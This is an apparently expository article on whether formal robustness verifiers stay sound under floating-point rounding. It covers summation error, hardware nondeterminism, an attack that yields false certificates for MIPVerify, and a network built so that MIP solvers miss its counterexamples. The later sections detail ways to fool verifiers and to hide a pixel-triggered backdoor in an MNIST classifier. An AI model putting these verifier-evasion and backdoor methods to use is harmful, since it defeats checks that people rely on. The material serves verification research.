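# Floating-point soundness of formal verifiers for tree ensembles and neural networks

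## Rounding, verifiers and what a certificate claims

A formal verifier for a machine learning model is a program that tries to prove a property of the model for every input in some region, whereas testing can only try inputs one at a time. People most often want to prove stability, which means that no small change to a given input, such as an image or a loan application, changes the model's answer. If the proof succeeds, the verifier issues a certificate for that region. Verifiers exist for neural networks and for tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, which add or average the outputs of many decision trees.

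With few exceptions, the proofs concern a model that computes with real numbers. The program people run stores numbers in a finite format and rounds after almost every operation, so its results differ slightly from those in the proof. The difference is usually too small to notice, but a certificate allows no exceptions, so a single input where rounding changes the answer makes it false. Since 2021, researchers have produced such inputs for several published verifiers. Floating-point soundness is the question of whether certificates remain true when rounding is taken into account.

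### Floating-point numbers and rounded sums

A floating-point format is a finite set of numbers that a computer can store. Each is a significand (the significant digits, in binary) times a power of two. Because the significand has a fixed length, the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. In float32, neighbours just above 1 are 2^-23 apart, while those just above 2^24 (16,777,216) are 2 apart, so the odd whole numbers there cannot be stored. When the exact result of an operation falls between two neighbours, the operation has to return one of them. Under the usual rule, round-to-nearest, it returns the closer one, or the one whose last binary digit is 0 if both are equally close.

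The unit roundoff, u for short, is the largest relative error that one rounded operation can make. For addition this means that the computed value of a + b equals (a + b)(1 + δ) for some δ between −u and u. With p binary digits in the significand, u is 2^-p. (Overflow and extremely small products fall outside this rule, and a careful error analysis has to treat them separately.)

| Format | Significant binary digits | Unit roundoff u | First whole number it cannot store |
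|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2^-8, about 0.004 | 257 |
| float16 | 11 | 2^-11, about 0.0005 | 2,049 |
| float32 | 24 | 2^-24, about 6 × 10^-8 | 16,777,217 |
| float64 | 53 | 2^-53, about 1.1 × 10^-16 | 9,007,199,254,740,993 |

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 to show why a rounding error of six parts in a hundred million may not be harmless. The exact answer is 1. A float32 program that works from left to right returns 0, because 2^24 + 1 is exactly halfway between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, and the tie rounds to 2^24. If the program subtracts 2^24 from 2^24 before adding 1, it returns 1. In float64 every intermediate result can be represented exactly, so the answer is 1 in any order.

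These models compute many long sums, and the code seldom adds the terms in one fixed order. A processor that can add eight numbers at once keeps eight running totals and merges them at the end. A GPU splits the work among thousands of threads. All of these orders are valid, but they can give different results because of rounding.

A standard bound limits the damage. For n numbers x₁ to xₙ, with (n − 1)u below 1,

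|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ [(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)] × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for checking neural network results computed on other people's GPUs, states the bound for numbers added one after another, but it holds for every summation order. However a program groups n numbers, it performs n − 1 additions, so no number passes through more than n − 1 of them. Each addition multiplies that number's contribution by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. At most n − 1 such factors change the contribution by no more than the fraction in the formula, and adding these errors over all the numbers gives the bound.

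When a program adds 1,000 float32 numbers, the rounding error is at most about 6 × 10^-5 times the sum of their absolute values. If the program adds them in pairs, then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on, each number goes through only ten additions and the bound falls to about 6 × 10^-7. A verifier may use the smaller bound only if it knows that the program adds this way.

The bound grows with the absolute values of the terms, regardless of the size of the result, so it can be large relative to the result when large terms cancel. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in float32, it allows an error of about 4, although the exact answer is 1. Real errors tend to be much smaller. Yao and colleagues compared four types of GPU and found that the differences for transformers, the networks behind language models, were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. They also give a tighter bound that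 treats rounding errors as random. It grows with the square root of n and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. This is enough for their purpose, but a verifier cannot rely on it, because a certificate must also hold for inputs whose rounding errors exceed the bound.

### Robustness, and how verifiers try to prove it

A model is locally robust at an input x, for a radius ε, if it gives every input within distance ε of x the same class as x. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses Euclidean distance, while many other verifiers use the largest change to any single feature. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 under the second measure allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1 at once.

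The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. As long as the class of x keeps a positive margin throughout the region, the model is robust there. Verifiers therefore work on a question about numbers: how low can the margin go? (At exactly zero two classes tie, and the program picks one by convention, often the one listed first.)

A verifier is sound if every certificate it issues is true. It is complete if, in exact arithmetic, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, meaning an input in the region for which the property fails. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete, and sometimes return "unknown". Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because one that always returned "unknown" would still be sound.

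A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by stored weights, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. In a ReLU network, the unit then replaces a negative total with 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged. The last layer skips this step, and its totals are the class scores. The ReLU step is exact in floating point because it only selects one of two stored numbers. The rounding comes from the products and sums. A unit that reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image performs 784 multiplications and 784 additions, and its rounded total then feeds the units of the next layer.

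To evaluate each tree in an ensemble, the program compares one input feature with a stored threshold at each node and goes left or right. After a few comparisons it reaches a leaf, which holds one number or one number per class. The ensemble's score is the sum or average of the leaf values its trees reach. Comparing two stored numbers involves no rounding, but adding the leaf values does. Because the input affects the score only through the outcomes of the comparisons, the thresholds divide the input space into finitely many boxes. The score is constant inside each box and may jump at its boundaries.

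One way to find the lowest margin is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, the verifier writes each unit's sum as a linear equation and the region as limits on the inputs. The ReLU step needs a switch. Suppose the total a that enters it must lie between a negative number L and a positive number U, and let z be the output. With a variable d that can only be 0 or 1, the constraints

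z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ U·d, z ≤ a − L(1 − d)

force z = a when d is 1 and z = 0 when d is 0. A solver then searches over the switches. It saves work by first letting d take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easier problem whose lowest margin can only be lower. If even that is positive, the solver can discard the whole group of switch settings. For a tree ensemble, the switches mark which leaf each tree reaches, further constraints rule out combinations of leaves that no input could produce, and the margin is a weighted sum of the switches.

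If the lowest margin is positive, the region is robust, and if it is negative, the solver's solution is a counterexample. The method is therefore complete in exact arithmetic, but for ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, and the running time can grow exponentially with the number of switches. The solvers also work in floating point, not exact arithmetic, and accept a constraint that holds to within a small tolerance.

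Bound propagation needs less computation. It calculates lower and upper limits on the network's values, layer by layer. If two inputs each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and after a ReLU step between 0 and 0.2. At the last layer, these intervals give a lower limit on the margin, and if that limit is positive, the region is robust. The intervals can be too wide because they don't capture how values depend on each other. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2. This slack builds up from layer to layer. Methods such as DeepPoly and CROWN reduce it by using linear formulas in the inputs instead of intervals alone. If the limits are still too loose, a branch-and-bound verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again on each, which can make the method complete. Careful implementations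 round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that their own rounding can widen an interval but never shrink it.

### Three computations and two kinds of soundness

A certificate involves three calculations, and any two of them can disagree. The first is the model in real arithmetic, with its stored weights or leaf values and no rounding. The second is the verifier's own calculation, which usually runs in floating point too. The third is the deployed execution, which is the model as it runs, with its number format, summation order, library and hardware. Szász and colleagues treat the deployed execution as a mathematical object in its own right, whose inputs are only the numbers that the format can store. If the order of addition varies from run to run, its output for a single input is a set of possible results, and robustness requires all of them to be safe.

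A verifier has real-arithmetic soundness if every certificate it issues is true of the model computed without rounding, and execution soundness if every certificate is true of the deployed execution. Szász and colleagues call these theoretical and practical soundness. Neither implies the other. Rounding can create a counterexample that the real-arithmetic model does not have. Conversely, a float32 program may give the right class at every input it can store while the real-arithmetic model has a counterexample between two of those inputs. Users need execution soundness because they run the program.

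Murray separates rounding in the network's execution from rounding in the verifier's own computation. Suppose that rounding moves no deployed score by more than D from its real-arithmetic value anywhere in the region, and that the verifier's own rounding can overstate its lower limit on the margin by at most V. The real-arithmetic margin is then at least the computed limit minus V. The deployed margin compares two scores, each off by up to D, so it can be lower by another 2D. A certificate is therefore safe for the deployed execution if the computed limit exceeds V + 2D. Calculating with exact fractions, or rounding every limit outward, removes V but not D. A verifier with flawless arithmetic can still certify a region in which the running model has a counterexample, because its proof applies to the real-arithmetic function, not the deployed one. Measuring D only at x is not enough, because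 the counterexample may be anywhere in the region.

Intervals with outward rounding also take care of D if the verifier adds the same numbers in the same order and format as the program. In the earlier example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in float32, a verifier that works from left to right bounds the first sum between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, so its final interval runs from 0 to 2. This interval contains both the exact answer, 1, and the 0 that a left-to-right program returns. A verifier that subtracts first never has to round, so its interval contains only the exact answer and excludes the program's 0.

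Szász and colleagues prove that, in general, an interval calculation contains the deployed program's result if the environment is deterministic and the calculation follows the program's order of operations. They also show that if the program may add terms in any order, it can return a result outside the verifier's interval for some sums. They then built networks that misbehave only under a particular number format or summation order.

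### One network, many outputs

How much this matters depends partly on how much deployed executions vary. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran trained image classifiers on 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory. For a single model and input, the 75 platforms returned up to 26 different output vectors.

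On CPUs, the outputs differed because the summation order depended on how many numbers each instruction added at once and how many cores shared the work. On GPUs, the software timed several convolution algorithms just before the first run and kept the fastest, so the choice could depend on what else the machine was doing. One NVIDIA P100 produced four different outputs in 33 sessions with the same model and image. Moving one network from float32 to float64 cut the number of distinct outputs across a group of CPU platforms from nine to four.

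The predicted label rarely changed on natural images, but it can change when two classes are almost tied. In their conference slides, Schlögl and colleagues show an input that two Intel processors labelled "Shirt" with confidence 0.50000011 and an AMD processor labelled "Coat" with confidence 0.49999996.

That work used TensorFlow 2.5, which is now old, but newer hardware and software behave the same way. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*. They multiplied two 100-by-100 matrices, one filled with 0.02 and the other with 0.005, and added up the diagonal of the product, which should give exactly 1. In float32, an NVIDIA A100 returned 0.99999994, which is 1 unit of roundoff too low, and the newer H100 returned 0.99999905, which is 16 units too low. The calculation adds 10,000 products, and the worst-case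 error bound for that is roughly 0.0006.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven float32 matrix products with NVIDIA's own library on an A100, an L40S and an H100. None gave bit-for-bit identical results on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output elements differed, by at most about 5 × 10^-6 of the output's scale. This agrees well with Yao and colleagues, who measured typical average differences of 10^-6 to 10^-5 per operation across four GPU types with the libraries' deterministic settings on.

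Differences of a few millionths matter only if the margin is about as small. Coarser formats can matter at much larger margins, and near-ties are common in at least one widely used model. In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) ran AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them, on six kinds of hardware. The program proposes five candidate structures and returns the one with the highest score. By default, the main part of the network runs in bfloat16, whose unit roundoff is 65,536 times that of float32.

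Switching between two generations of Google's AI chips changed the top-ranked candidate in 18% of 300 predictions, even with the same inputs, weights and random seed. Scores shifted by a median of 0.0003, while the median gap between the two best candidates was only 0.0012. The top candidate changed in 38% of predictions in the fifth with the smallest gaps and 7% in the fifth with the largest. Most of these changes were harmless because the competing structures were nearly alike. Running the main part in float32, with full-precision matrix products, reduced the rate of changes to between 0.3% and 2% across ten pairs of devices, but took about 50% longer.

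Outputs also vary between platforms for reasons other than rounding. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, assembled test models from pieces of about 4,000 real ones and ran 87,840 of them on accelerators from five vendors. They counted a disagreement only when outputs differed by more than a small tolerance, which excluded most ordinary last-digit differences. The share of models that disagreed with NVIDIA's results was 0.2% on AMD hardware, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei and 14.1% on a Mac. The causes included faulty operations, such as a padding routine on the Mac that overwrote existing data when the padding was too large. No bound built from u covers such a bug. An execution-sound certificate therefore has to assume that the hardware and library follow the floating-point standard, which is a substantial assumption on some platforms.

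Engineers can remove much of the variation that comes from rounding, but changing a setting is not enough. A flag that requests deterministic operations made one of Pazienza's GPUs return identical results every time, but they still differed from the Google chips' results as much as before. Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix routines that set the summation order from the matrices' shapes alone and use only operations whose results the floating-point standard specifies to the last bit. All seven of their test matrix products matched exactly on all three GPUs. The routines cover a language model's linear layers, while attention and normalization still use ordinary code.

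A fixed order of operations helps a verifier greatly because it shrinks the set of possible results to one that interval arithmetic can follow. Szász and colleagues expect execution-sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order, since covering every order a program might use seems to require too much computation to be practical.

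## Adversarial images for networks certified by a complete verifier

Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because their analysis has no slack. An incomplete verifier underestimates the lowest margin in a region, so it usually fails to certify a region where that margin is barely above zero. A complete verifier certifies such a region, but a tiny rounding error when the network runs can then change the network's answer. Jia and Rinard (2020) turned this weakness into a systematic attack in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. In its main version, the attacker can choose the inputs but cannot change the network.

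The attack targeted MIPVerify, the verifier from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). MIPVerify writes the robustness question as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and passes it to a commercial solver. It first bounds the input to each ReLU unit. If the input keeps one sign throughout the perturbation region, the unit needs no binary variable, which helped Tjeng and colleagues verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units. For one MNIST classifier and a perturbation radius of 0.1, they found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and certified all the others. They called the result the classifier's exact adversarial accuracy, but it is exact only for the network in real arithmetic, and only if the solver's rounding errors don't change the results.

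### Certified inputs with almost no margin

Jia and Rinard first show that barely certified inputs always exist. For an input x and a class t, let f(x) be the lowest margin of t within distance ε of x, computed in real arithmetic. The region around x can be correctly certified for class t if f(x) is positive. Suppose that the network is continuous, robustly assigns at least one input to class t, and assigns at least one other input to a different class. Then for any E > 0, there is an input x with 0 < f(x) < E.

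The network is continuous, so f is continuous. At the robust input f is positive, and at the input with a different class it is negative, because the margin of t is negative at that input and the input belongs to its own region. Along the straight line between the two inputs, f therefore takes every value in between, including values between 0 and E.

Almost any useful neural network meets these conditions, but tree ensembles do not, because their scores jump at the boundaries of the boxes. An ensemble has only finitely many possible margins, so its smallest positive margin is a fixed number, though it may be tiny.

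An E smaller than the network's rounding errors doesn't guarantee a false certificate, because the errors must also lower the margin at an input near the worst one. An attacker can find such an input by trial and error, since tiny changes to the input produce new rounding errors. Jia and Rinard demonstrated this sensitivity by changing one pixel of a certified image by up to 10^-6 in either direction. No ReLU unit switched on or off, so the scores would have changed linearly in real arithmetic. In the running network, they jumped irregularly, by around 10^-6 in four implementations and by a few times 10^-4 in a fifth.

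### From a certified image to a counterexample

The attack starts with a natural image that MIPVerify certifies and dims it by multiplying every pixel by a number α between 0 and 1. A binary search narrows down the brightness at which the certificate only just holds. It starts with the interval from α = 0, an all-black image, to α = 1, where the verifier succeeds, and at each step keeps the half in which the verdict changes. After about 24 steps, a certified α and an uncertified one are within 10^-7 of each other. The solver often becomes extremely slow as the gap closes. If it exceeds a time limit, the search divides the remaining gap into 16 parts and tests the points between them instead.

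The second step finds the input with the smallest margin in the region around the dimmed image. A verifier returns an input only when a property fails, and the margin is positive throughout this region. Jia and Rinard therefore have it check whether the margin stays above some number τ, which requires changing only the biases of the last layer. Another binary search finds two values of τ less than 10^-7 apart. The verifier proves that the margin stays above the lower value everywhere in the region, and it returns an input whose margin is not above the higher one. By the verifier's calculation, no other input in the region has a margin more than 10^-7 below this one's.

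The third step runs the actual program instead of the verifier. Starting from the worst input, it adds random numbers between −2 × 10^-7 and 2 × 10^-7 to one small patch of pixels at a time. If a change lowers the margin the program computes, the search keeps it. If a pixel leaves the permitted region, the search moves it back to the edge. The attack succeeds if the margin is negative after 1,000 passes over the image. Each implementation rounds differently, so this step has to run separately for each one.

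Jia and Rinard also accepted a counterexample only if every pixel met the limits in both float32 and float64, the format that the solver uses. This excluded trivial successes, in which a pixel could appear to be within the radius in float32 but lie slightly outside it in float64.

### Eighty-two false certificates

The experiment used MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), with a radius of 2/255. The network for each dataset had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Jia and Rinard trained both networks on adversarially altered images and used a method from *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) that encourages ReLU units to keep the same sign throughout a region. This reduces the number of switches in the MILP, and Xiao and colleagues found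 that it made verification 4 to 13 times faster. MIPVerify reported that the networks were provably robust on 94.63% of MNIST test images and 44.73% of CIFAR-10 test images.

Because the verifier was too slow for a large test, they drew 32 certified images at random from each set. They attacked each image on five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases.

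| Convolution method | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) | Total (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| GPU, NVIDIA's implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| GPU, NVIDIA's Winograd method | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| All five | 16 | 66 | 82 |

Jia and Rinard attribute the 238 failures to solver timeouts, which left the search with an input whose margin was still large, and to differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the program's. The failures are therefore not evidence that the other certificates were true. The running network's margin at the start of the third step was as high as 3.7. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where this margin was below 8.3 × 10^-7, and in 18 of those the margin was already negative before any random changes. The highest starting margin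 from which the attack succeeded was 3.2 × 10^-4, so the success rate depends heavily on how close to zero the solver could bring the margin in the time allowed.

One published example is a dimmed image of a handwritten 7. The running network gives it a margin of 2.5, which does not suggest that its certificate is fragile, but each of the five implementations labels some image within the radius as a 2. For the four implementations other than Winograd, the margins of these counterexamples lie between −1.2 × 10^-7 and −3.6 × 10^-7, which is one to three times the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers just above 1. For Winograd the margin is −6.9 × 10^-4.

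These counterexamples prove that the certificates are false for the deployed executions, but they don't show which calculation went wrong. Rounding in the running network may have changed the class, or MIPVerify may have missed a counterexample that also exists in real arithmetic, since Jia and Rinard allowed for a numerical error of 3 × 10^-6 in the verifier when they set up the second step. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network to show that errors inside the solver can be exploited on their own.

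All 82 false certificates are for images whose brightness the search had tuned towards the point where the certificate fails. Jia and Rinard did not attack the certificates of the original test images. The random changes are also too small for ordinary image files, which usually store brightness in steps of 1/255, nearly 20,000 times the largest random change. An attacker would have to feed floating-point numbers directly to the network.

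An ordinary image can have a false certificate of this kind only if its lowest margin happens to be almost zero. If the lowest margins of certified images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one in a million would be below 10^-6, and about one in 10,000 would be below 10^-4, the threshold that matters for Winograd. Murray searched for such cases among the certified test images of three normally trained networks, at standard radii and with ordinary pixel values, and found none. That search used a more conservative certifier than MIPVerify, so it does not rule out such cases for complete verifiers. Still, accidental failures are probably rare when a network runs in float32, and the attack matters mainly where someone can choose the inputs.

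### Why Winograd convolution was the easiest to exploit

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. Each output is the sum of the pixels under the filter, each multiplied by its weight. Direct methods perform these multiplications and add the results. The Winograd method computes several neighbouring outputs together, which uses fewer multiplications but adds terms that later have to cancel.

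The smallest case has a filter with three weights, w₁ to w₃, four pixels in a row, x₁ to x₄, and two outputs:

y₁ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and y₂ = w₁x₂ + w₂x₃ + w₃x₄.

Computed directly, these need six multiplications. The Winograd method needs four:

m₁ = (x₁ − x₃)·w₁
m₂ = (x₂ + x₃)·(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/2
m₃ = (x₃ − x₂)·(w₁ − w₂ + w₃)/2
m₄ = (x₂ − x₄)·w₃

The outputs are then y₁ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and y₂ = m₂ − m₃ − m₄. (The combinations of weights don't count, because the program can compute them once and reuse them for every image.) In the sum for y₁, the product w₁x₃ appears with a minus sign in m₁ and a plus sign in m₂ + m₃. The two cancel in real arithmetic, but in floating point their rounding errors remain, as those of the large terms did in 2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

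The errors grow as the method computes more outputs at once. It treats the pixels and the filter as polynomials, evaluates both at a set of chosen points such as 0, 1, −1, 2 and −2, multiplies the values, and recovers the outputs from the products. More outputs require more points, and the calculation uses high powers of them. For example, computing eight outputs in a row with 4 as one of the points involves multiplying by 4^7, or 16,384.

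Barabasz, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Error Analysis and Improving the Accuracy of Winograd Convolution*, derived a worst-case error bound that grows at least exponentially with the number of points, and the errors they measured followed the same pattern. With 3-by-3 filters in float32, direct convolution had an error of 4.6 × 10^-8. The Winograd method had an error of 3.3 × 10^-7 when it computed blocks of 4 by 4 outputs, and 1.1 × 10^-4 with blocks of 11 by 11, over 2,000 times the direct error. Direct convolution used 9 multiplications per output, while the Winograd method used 2.25 with the smaller blocks and 1.4 with the larger ones.

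According to Jia and Rinard, NVIDIA's routine produces 9-by-9 blocks of outputs for 5-by-5 filters. This takes 13 points in each direction, as many as the 11-by-11 blocks that Barabasz and colleagues measured. As expected with that many points, this implementation's scores fluctuated about a hundred times as much as the others'. The larger fluctuations let the random search succeed from larger starting margins, and so even when the solver had stopped further from zero. MIPVerify had issued one certificate per image, which was not specific to any of the five methods.

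The choice of points also matters, especially in coarser formats. In *NOVA*, Lohia (2025) ran six image classifiers in float16 with blocks of 6 by 6 outputs and the usual whole-number points, and their accuracy fell to between 4.7% and 10.8%. Replacing most of the whole numbers with fractions such as 3/5 and 7/6 brought it back to at least 75%. Errors large enough to cause that drop can change the predicted class even for inputs that are not near-ties.

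### How merging layers misled an incomplete verifier

Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier from Zhang, Weng and colleagues' *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines. It then works backwards from the scores to the input, multiplying the weights of successive layers, until it has a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. When ε limits the change to each pixel, the lowest value of this function in the region is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of its coefficients' absolute values.

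CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, all of which MIPVerify had certified. CROWN bounds the ReLU function with straight lines, and the gap between those lines and the function makes its estimate of the margin too low. On the dimmed images, this error was larger than the tiny remaining margin.

This protection depends on the network. If a unit's total keeps one sign throughout the region, both straight lines coincide with the ReLU step and the gap disappears. Jia and Rinard built a network in which this happens at every unit, so their attacker supplies the weights as well as the inputs. This is realistic if an organisation uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an outsider's model.

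The network passes a 13-by-13 image through a convolutional layer and two fully connected layers with random weights. The biases keep every ReLU in these layers active for all inputs in the region. A single ReLU unit follows, with output u. Its bias is as high as possible without its pre-activation ever exceeding zero in the region, so u should always be 0. The network's two class scores are u and the constant 10^-7. In real arithmetic, the second class therefore wins everywhere in the region, and CROWN certifies this result.

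When every ReLU is active, consecutive layers amount to a single linear function, and verifiers usually merge them to leave fewer ReLU steps to analyse. Merging multiplies the weight matrices together first, but the running network applies the layers one at a time and rounds at every stage, so its total can differ. For example, if one layer adds 2^24 and the next subtracts it, the merged version returns an input of 1 unchanged, while a float32 program that runs the layers in turn returns 0.

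To find a counterexample, Jia and Rinard started at the corner of the region where the total should reach its maximum of zero and made random changes as before, for up to 10,000 passes. On all five implementations, rounding error pushed u above 10^-7 and the first class won. Rounding CROWN's merged calculation outward would not have prevented this, because that calculation does not follow the program's order of operations.

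Scores of 0 and 10^-7 would look suspicious, but an extra layer can disguise them by multiplying both by 10^7 and clipping the results to between −2 and 2. The scores are then 0 and 1 in real arithmetic, and the rounding error is magnified to the same scale. No single weight needs to be as large as 10^7, because several layers that each multiply by 10 have the same effect.

### Whether a safety margin would help

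A user could leave some room for error, for instance by running MIPVerify with a radius of 0.1 and relying on the certificate only up to 0.09999. For the handwritten 7, the margin is 2.5 at the centre and the lowest margin within a radius of 0.1 is close to 0, so reducing the radius by 0.00001 raises the lowest margin by roughly 0.00025 on average. That is almost 700 times the largest shortfall on the four implementations other than Winograd. But the Winograd counterexample had a margin of −0.00069, so this reduction might not exclude it.

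Jia and Rinard reject the idea because nothing guarantees that the chosen reduction is large enough. They note that no complete verifier using floating point came with such a guarantee, and that the gap between the true and certified radii could be much larger for some networks. Other researchers had seen MIPVerify return NaN, the floating-point code for an undefined result, on networks after pruning some of their weights.

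Requiring the margin to exceed a fixed threshold also fails against an attacker who controls the weights. In real arithmetic, the disguised network has a margin of 1 throughout the region, so it would pass a threshold of 0.5, but its margin can fall to −1 when the program runs.

This objection rules out any allowance chosen without examining the network. Subtracting V + 2D, where V covers the verifier's rounding and 2D covers the program's, is still sound if someone has proved values of V and D for the particular weights, region and implementation. The necessary allowance may well be tiny for ordinary float32 networks, but MIPVerify does not calculate it.

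An exact solver would not be sufficient either, because its answers would hold only for a network program that also computes exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered exact arithmetic. They suggest quantized networks, which restrict values to coarse steps so that a program can round the errors away, and verifiers that bound the rounding errors in both the verifier's and the network's calculations. The bounds on the network's errors depend on how its program computes, so switching to Winograd convolution or bfloat16 can invalidate a certificate even though the weights stay the same. Jia and Rinard therefore ask the developers of such verifiers to specify which implementations their certificates cover.

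## A network built to make the solver's answer wrong

The 82 counterexamples to MIPVerify's certificates did not show whether the error came from running the network or from the verifier. Zombori and colleagues designed a network whose program computes the decisive value exactly, while the solver behind MIPVerify gets it wrong. The scores are also far apart, so the result doesn't depend on a near-tie.

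### What a solver accepts as true

MIPVerify usually relies on the commercial solver Gurobi, which cannot require every constraint to hold exactly, because rounding would then make it reject correct solutions. The Gurobi manual's chapter *Tolerances and User-Scaling* says that, by default, a constraint counts as satisfied if the solution violates it by no more than 10^-6 (the feasibility tolerance). A variable that must be a whole number counts as whole if it is within 10^-5 of one (the integrality tolerance). Both tolerances are absolute, so they do not change with the size of the other numbers in the constraint.

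The constraint z ≤ U·d forces a ReLU unit's output z to 0 when its switch d is 0. But if U is 10^6, the solver may set d to 0.0000099999 and treat it as 0, which allows z to be almost 10. If U is 1,000, the same d allows z to be only almost 0.01, so a tight limit U for each unit improves accuracy as well as speed.

Tolerances alone mostly cause false counterexamples, which are less dangerous than missed ones. They widen the set of solutions the solver accepts, so they don't remove real counterexamples. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on 225 problems that are robust by construction. Three verifiers reported a total of eight false counterexamples, and Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them to numerical tolerances.

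A verifier issues a certificate when its solver reports that the search for a counterexample is infeasible, so the certificate is false if the solver has missed a real solution. Rounding can cause this when a problem mixes very large and very small numbers. Gurobi's manual gives the example of a linear program that Gurobi normally solves in 0.03 seconds. Multiplying the program's variables by random factors of up to 10^8 changes only the units, but the coefficients then ranged from 3 × 10^-13 to 10^15, and Gurobi reported that the problem was "infeasible or unbounded". Gurobi recommends keeping coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other.

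### One input and two classes

The network from Zombori and colleagues has a single input x between 0 and 1. In the version they plot, its units compute

A = max(0, x − 0.5)
B = max(0, 1 − 3A)
C = max(0, 10^17·B − 10^17 + 1)
D = max(0, 1 − 2C)

C and D are the scores of the two classes, and the first class wins if C is at least as large as D. (The 10^17 that C subtracts comes from one more unit, whose output is always 1.)

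At x = 0.25, A is 0 and B is 1. The two large terms in C cancel, leaving C = 1 and D = 0, so the network predicts the first class. At x = 0.75, A and B are both 0.25, and the sum in C is about −7.5 × 10^16, which the ReLU sets to 0. D is then 1, so the network predicts the second class. The prediction changes almost exactly at 0.5, so the network is not robust over the interval.

The result depends on when the final "+ 1" in C is added. The program adds this bias last, after the large terms have cancelled, and gets exactly 1. But a calculation that runs 10^17 + 1 − 10^17 returns 0, because float64 numbers near 10^17 are 16 apart. C would then be 0 and the second class would win for every x.

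A solver can lose the 1 through the order in which it combines constraints, which its own, often proprietary, methods determine. Solvers also commonly rescale constraints, and dividing this one by 10^17 would shrink the 1 to 10^-17, far below the tolerance of 10^-6. Even a tiny error in B can lose the 1. If the solver set B to the largest float64 number below 1, about 1 − 1.1 × 10^-16, the total in C would fall from 1 to about −10.

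MIPVerify's preparatory step could make such an error permanent. Before the main search, MIPVerify computes limits for each ReLU unit, partly with the solver, and replaces any unit whose upper limit is not positive with the constant 0. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that the usual switch constraints reproduce a ReLU unit exactly if the limits are valid. If the solver reports an upper limit of 0 for C when the true limit is 1, the main search receives a network in which the first class can never win. Even a perfect search would then find no counterexample. This explanation is likely but hard to confirm, because commercial solvers don't expose their intermediate steps.

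Zombori and colleagues replaced the −3 in B with each of 500 random values between −15 and −2, and 10^17 with each power of two from 2^54 to 2^70, which gave 8,500 networks. They tested every network with the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source GLPK. MIPVerify used each solver to search for a counterexample within distance 1 of x = 0.75, which covers every valid input, and all three solvers reported every time that none existed.

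Weights of 10^17 are easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues also spread each one over 20 or 50 layers whose weights multiply to the same number. For 2^54, the average weight is about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. These networks misled all three solvers in 92% to 99% of cases at 2^54, depending on the slope of B and the number of layers, and in every case at higher values. Gurobi's manual warns users about the same technique. Replacing a coefficient of 10^6 with a chain of six constraints that each multiply by 10 makes the problem look more numerically stable, but a permitted violation of 10^-6 at one end can still become an error of 1 at the other.

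### A hidden switch in an MNIST classifier

Zombori and colleagues then used the construction to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input pattern, to an existing classifier. This was the MNIST network for which Tjeng and colleagues had reported counterexamples on 4.38% of test images at a radius of 0.1. The added units read the top left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST image. If that pixel exceeds 0.05, the switch turns on and later layers move the prediction to the next digit, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. Otherwise the original scores decide the class.

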